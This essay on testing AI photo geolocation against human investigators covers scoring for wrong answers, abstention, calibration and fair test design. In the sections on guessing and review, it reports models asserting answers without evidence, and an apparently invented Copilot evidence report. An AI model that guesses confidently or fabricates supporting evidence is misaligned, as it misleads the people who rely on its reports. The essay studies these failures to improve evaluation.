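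Full Fact's check of the Temboro video shows that a fact-checker may not need a model's help until late in the work. According to Pixel Envy's *‘How A.I. Helped Locate a Viral Video’s True Origin’ Was by Ignoring*, an ordinary reverse image search first led the fact-checker to a TikTok video tagged with an Islamic school in Temboro. Full Fact then had the town but still needed the street, so it gave ChatGPT the school's name and stills from a clearer video and asked for coordinates. Neither the place ChatGPT returned nor anywhere nearby matched the original video. Pixel Envy argues that typing the school's name into Google Maps would have achieved as much.

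## Whether investigators' practice should be the benchmark, and how to measure it

No published test appears to have given professional investigators and current models the same photos, so no measurements show which is better at investigators' work. The arguments for still comparing models with investigators are based on what that work involves.

### Why investigators are a good comparison

Newsrooms and human-rights groups rely on verified locations, so they could judge whether a model is fit for their work better from a test of verification than from a GeoGuessr score.

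Verification is only one use of geolocation. Postma and Ramalho point out that Anthropic's post was about locating photos for military and intelligence purposes such as targeting. Someone choosing a target needs the exact building at least as much as a human-rights researcher does, so the investigators' standard suits Anthropic's question better than a median error of 37 km.

Investigators can help design a test because they know how precise a location must be to support a particular claim. Airwars, for example, distinguishes between an "exact" location and a "nearby landmark". Requiring exact locations doesn't itself take investigators' help, since anyone can write a scoring rule with a 50-metre band.

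The investigators' emphasis on proof and abstention is harder to find elsewhere. Talreja and colleagues think the gap between human experts and machines is much larger in "explainability and auditability" than in accuracy. Models also give less stable answers than a repeatable procedure should. When the WITNESS staff writing for the Reuters Institute added snow and fog to a photo of the Sahara, several models gave inconsistent or wrong locations, including Mongolia.

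A model with a good enough track record might not need to show its evidence. If it were right about 99.9% of photos like the one in question, most readers would accept its answer without checking details such as rooftops. This seems reasonable for routine questions but not for contested ones. A government accused of a killing will dispute the particular video, as Cameroon's and Ethiopia's did, and the model's accuracy on other photos doesn't settle that dispute. That accuracy is also little help if somebody has doctored the picture to mislead the model.

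Investigators also face more serious consequences for mistakes than game players, who only lose a round. Postma and Ramalho write that Bellingcat's reputation depends on pinpoint accuracy, and courts typically rely on human investigators to testify about how they verified material, according to the Reuters Institute. This gives investigators a strong reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that their answers are right, and the worst consequences of a wrong location may fall on the people who live there.

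### Objections

The most serious problem is that investigators' error rate is unknown, and neither the one small experiment with professionals nor the published cases can supply it. Someone should probably measure it. Until then, any claim that AI geolocates photos better or worse than investigators is unsupported.

Another objection is that an investigator may spend days on a photo when a model gives an answer in a minute, and a score that ignores time doesn't reflect the difference. Days of work are often justified for a location in a war-crimes case, but that argument doesn't cover the thousands of clips that nobody has time to examine.

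A published location is also usually the work of a team. It may depend on a reviewer, a tip from a resident and satellite imagery that the organisation bought, so comparing it with a model's answer to a single request is unfair. Test designers can remove most of the imbalance by giving the model the same imagery and letting it run several agents that check one another, although they would have to exclude tips or supply them to both sides.

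The choice of experts could bias the benchmark too. The Reuters Institute article warns that as open-source work becomes more professional, people increasingly define expertise by access to special tools and training, and undervalue what local journalists and documenters know. A human baseline made up only of analysts in London and Amsterdam would repeat this mistake and probably understate what people can do, because a resident may need only seconds to recognise a street that an analyst would need days to locate.

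The investigators' standard is the wrong one for privacy, because a model can endanger people without being able to prove where they are. Privacy International lists tracking and gendered threats among the risks, and it considers use by ordinary members of the public as well as experts. The model should be compared with what a stalker could have found without it, so the human baseline should be untrained people with ordinary search tools.

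Most of these objections apply to using investigators' practice as a score to beat, which requires measuring their performance under stated conditions, and much less to using it as a procedure for models to follow. Even without knowing how often investigators are wrong, an evaluator can already check whether a model supports its answer with evidence that someone else can verify, and whether it declines to answer when the evidence is weak.

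The procedure also needs testing, because nobody seems to have measured how many errors each step removes. If reviewers approved wrong matches almost as readily as right ones, requiring models to pass the same review would achieve little.

### What a wrong location costs

An invented example shows why coverage and reliability can't be judged separately from the use of the answer. An investigator and a model each receive 100 photos. The investigator asserts 40 locations and gets 39 right. The model asserts all 100 and gets 55 right. Suppose a right location is worth one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention scores zero. Their scores are

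$$\text{investigator} = 39 - c, \qquad \text{model} = 55 - 45c$$

The scores are equal when 44*c* = 16, so the investigator is ahead once *c* exceeds about 0.36.

| Cost of a wrong location (*c*) | Investigator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 55 |
| 0.36 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| 1 | 38 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | −170 |
| 19 | 20 | −800 |

Once *c* exceeds about 1.2, publishing the model's answers unchecked is worse than publishing nothing.

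People rarely state a value for *c*, but their behaviour implies one. If someone thinks a location has probability *p* of being right, asserting it gains *p* points on average and loses (1 − *p*)*c*. Asserting therefore pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

An organisation that publishes a location only when it is at least 95% sure is acting as if *c* were 19. For an investigator who wants only leads, a wrong one may take just a few minutes to check, so *c* is close to zero and the model is the better source. A stalker may also treat *c* as close to zero, although a stranger living at the wrong address would set it much higher.

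If the investigator in the example spent three hours on each photo, the whole set took 300 hours. At *c* = 1 the investigator leads by 28 points, so each extra point took nearly 11 hours. That time is well worth spending on evidence of a massacre but is far too much for a holiday photo.

The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage because it answered every time. If it could rank its answers by confidence and gave only the top 45, of which 43 were right, it would score 43 − 2*c*, which is higher than the investigator's score until *c* reaches 4. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether models can identify their doubtful answers.

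### How often models guess when they don't know

Many leading models guess a lot. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The invented model above never declined, so its rate would be 100%, while the investigator, with one wrong answer and 60 abstentions, would have a rate below 2%.

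Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's newer models do no better, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The firm also publishes a net score, which is equivalent to setting *c* to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is right on 58% and wrong on 4 or 5%, and Gemini 4 Argon is right on 48% and wrong on about 2%. If a wrong answer subtracted three times as much as a right answer added, the three models would score about the same. With *c* at 19, only Argon would score above zero.

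These rates come from factual questions in text and may not carry over to photos. For example, Bellingcat's test asked for coordinates, and Argon apparently never declined to answer, so a model that declines some questions in one test may answer every question in another.

Evidence from visual tasks also suggests that scoring affects whether models guess. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explored simulated spaces and answered questions about what was there, some of which had no answer. In 37% of its runs, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. In one run it wrote, "Table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Declining an answerable question earned nothing, so guessing was the rational strategy. Opus got the highest score for active exploration without rejecting any questions.

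GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to abstaining when it should, rejecting 84% of the unanswerable questions. But a high refusal rate doesn't always show caution. GLM-4.6V, an open model, declined about 30% of answerable questions whether or not it had found the evidence, and two other models declined more often when the evidence was in view. A geolocation test therefore needs photos with enough evidence as well as photos without it, or a model that refuses at random could score well.

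Asking models how confident they are may not solve the problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and compared the confidence it reported. In 64 to 73% of comparisons, its confidence in what it had seen hardly changed. After training meant to improve its confidence ratings, the figure was 70 to 79%. Larger models may behave differently, but a stated confidence of 90% needs checking against how often the model is right.

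Developers can instead use a rule outside the model to decide when it should abstain. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) scores each claim by how well the image supports it. It then uses examples with known answers to find the lowest cut-off score at which the upper confidence limit on the error rate stays below a chosen cap. The system asserts new claims that score above the cut-off and abstains on the rest. In borderline cases, it examines enlarged crops of the image before deciding.

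The same idea could work for locations, but it needs many test photos. To cap the error rate at 5% with 95% confidence, the model would have to assert at least 59 locations without a mistake. The cap would hold only for photos like those in the calibration set, so a threshold set on holiday pictures might fail badly on footage of a bombing.

Some systems already include a separate checking stage. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) describes one that proposes coordinates with a confidence score, a written reason and a list of checks to run. If the clues conflict, it lowers the score and records the conflict before it starts checking. This is quite close to how investigators treat a lead, so AI systems can follow their procedure too.

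### Guidance on human baselines

General guidance on comparing AI with people fairly consistently recommends testing both under the same conditions, but it varies on which people to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and external tools as the models, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

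Such a sample would be a poor standard for verification, since most adults have never matched a rooftop to a satellite image. It would suit a privacy test much better, because it resembles the people who might misuse a model.

The conditions under which people are tested can change whether AI models outperform them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce image question-answering tests. Fifty-two reported no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. In the paper's own experiment, with 153 people and 960 image questions, people were right 67% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 outperformed people in the first condition and 6 did in the second.

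Screen size may matter even more for geolocation, where a distant pole or sign can decide the answer. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, people in this experiment scored at most 61%, compared with a published human score of 99%. The participants saw a fixed-size picture and couldn't zoom in, but the comparison is approximate because the questions and answer format differed. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing zoom or labelling the human score as limited by the display. They also recommend giving people and models the same answer options, since changing the options alone shifted human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points.

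*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers a different field, but its reporting rules would work here. Developers should state how they recruited the human participants and describe any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If there was no human test, they should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and how they chose their alternative reference point.

Comparisons by companies that sell the models deserve little weight, even when the company discloses the comparison's main limits, as Anthropic did. The company chooses the photos, the prompt and the human comparison, and decides whether to publish. Outsiders usually can't repeat the test.

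### A fair test

An independent test would need at least three tasks, because a model could be good at one and poor at the others.

| Task | What participants receive | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A photo, sometimes with the city or region | Share within 50 m, 500 m, 5 km and 25 km; coverage and reliability at each distance |
| Verification | A photo and a claimed spot, which may be false | False claims accepted, true claims rejected, and whether the evidence passes review |
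| Timing | A photo with its place and date | Error in minutes, and whether the stated time window contains the true time |

The photos should be new, with GPS coordinates that the organisers keep private. Since phone GPS can be too inaccurate for a 50-metre band, especially between tall buildings, the photographers should also mark on a satellite image where they stood.

Bellingcat's public challenge site offers a ready-made format for the tasks. It has 114 puzzles, many on geolocation and a few on chronolocation, with official solutions that explain the steps. Organisers could use these for practice and to screen the human participants, but not to test models, because the solutions may be in their training data.

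The set should go beyond holiday photos to include night scenes, smoke, rubble, and villages without street-level imagery, and the organisers should compress the files as a messaging app would. Demolition sites and emergency-service training grounds could supply some of these scenes without endangering anyone. Real conflict footage would be better still if the people who filmed it kept the original files and agreed to its use. But companies may store what users upload, as the Reuters Institute article warns, so the organisers should leave out anything that could identify people who are still at risk.

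Some of the claimed locations in the verification task must be false, and participants shouldn't know how many. *GeoContext* (2026) names confirming false location claims as one of two failure modes in vision-language models, and the GroundTruth expert who was given the wrong search area made the same mistake. Some false claims should name another country, and others should be as close as a similar junction one street away. A few pictures should show no real scene. According to the Reuters Institute, ChatGPT and Gemini both declared an AI-generated "CCTV" image of Times Square genuine.

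For the timing task, participants should give a window as well as a best estimate, as Bellingcat recommends. A two-hour window that contains the true time is less useful than a twenty-minute window that contains it, but more useful than a twenty-minute window that misses it. Organisers should score timing separately from location, because even a perfect shadow measurement can't show which street a photo was taken on.

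Investigators and models should work from the same full-resolution files, with the same satellite images, street-level imagery, elevation data and search tools. Equal time limits are harder to interpret, because a model can run dozens of searches at once and so do far more work in two hours than a person can. Recording each side's best answer after 5 minutes, 30 minutes and 2 hours would show when each is ahead. The organisers should also report what the model cost to run, and test each model several times, since one good result may be luck. The Paper is considering repeated runs and time limits for its own next test.

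Investigators and models should both be allowed to abstain, and should be told the value of *c* beforehand. Otherwise, an investigator used to court work would decline photos for which a model would reasonably guess a location. The organisers could run the test once at *c* = 0 and once at *c* = 19, with different photos each time. If a model gives a location for the same share of photos in both runs, it isn't responding to the penalty for errors.

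Reviewers should then judge the evidence without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. People and models would fill in the same template, with fields for marked features, mismatches, rejected candidates and claimed precision. Someone also has to open the links and repeat the searches, or an invented report like Copilot's could pass. Since writing style may reveal the author, reviewers should guess whether a person or a model produced each file, and the organisers should publish how often the guesses are right. The most informative figure would be how many wrong locations the reviewers approve.

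Several investigators should attempt each photo independently. This would show how often professionals agree and how much the result depends on who took part. The main human benchmark should be a typical participant's score, with the best participant's score reported separately. At least some participants should know the region and its languages.

All this makes the test time-consuming. With 300 search photos, three investigators per photo and a two-hour limit, it could take 1,800 hours, or 60 hours each for 30 people. Even then, the error rate would be fairly uncertain. If a typical investigator asserted 120 of the 300 locations and got three wrong, the observed error rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 7%. This would be precise enough to distinguish investigators from a model that is wrong 45% of the time, but not from one that is wrong 4% of the time.

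The most useful test for newsrooms may be to compare investigators who use a model with investigators who don't. The test's organisers would assign photos to the two groups at random, because an investigator who has already located a photo knows the answer. They would also have to define "without a model" carefully, because Google's search engine now has an AI mode.

Working with a model could both help and harm. Suppose investigators who start from the model's 100 answers in the earlier example assert 50 locations and get 48 right. They find nine more places than the investigator working alone, but publish two errors instead of one. Their score, 48 − 2*c*, is higher than the lone investigator's as long as *c* is below 9. A newsroom looking for leads should therefore use the model, while a court team that wants to be 95% sure should keep its first search independent and bring the model in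 later, if at all.
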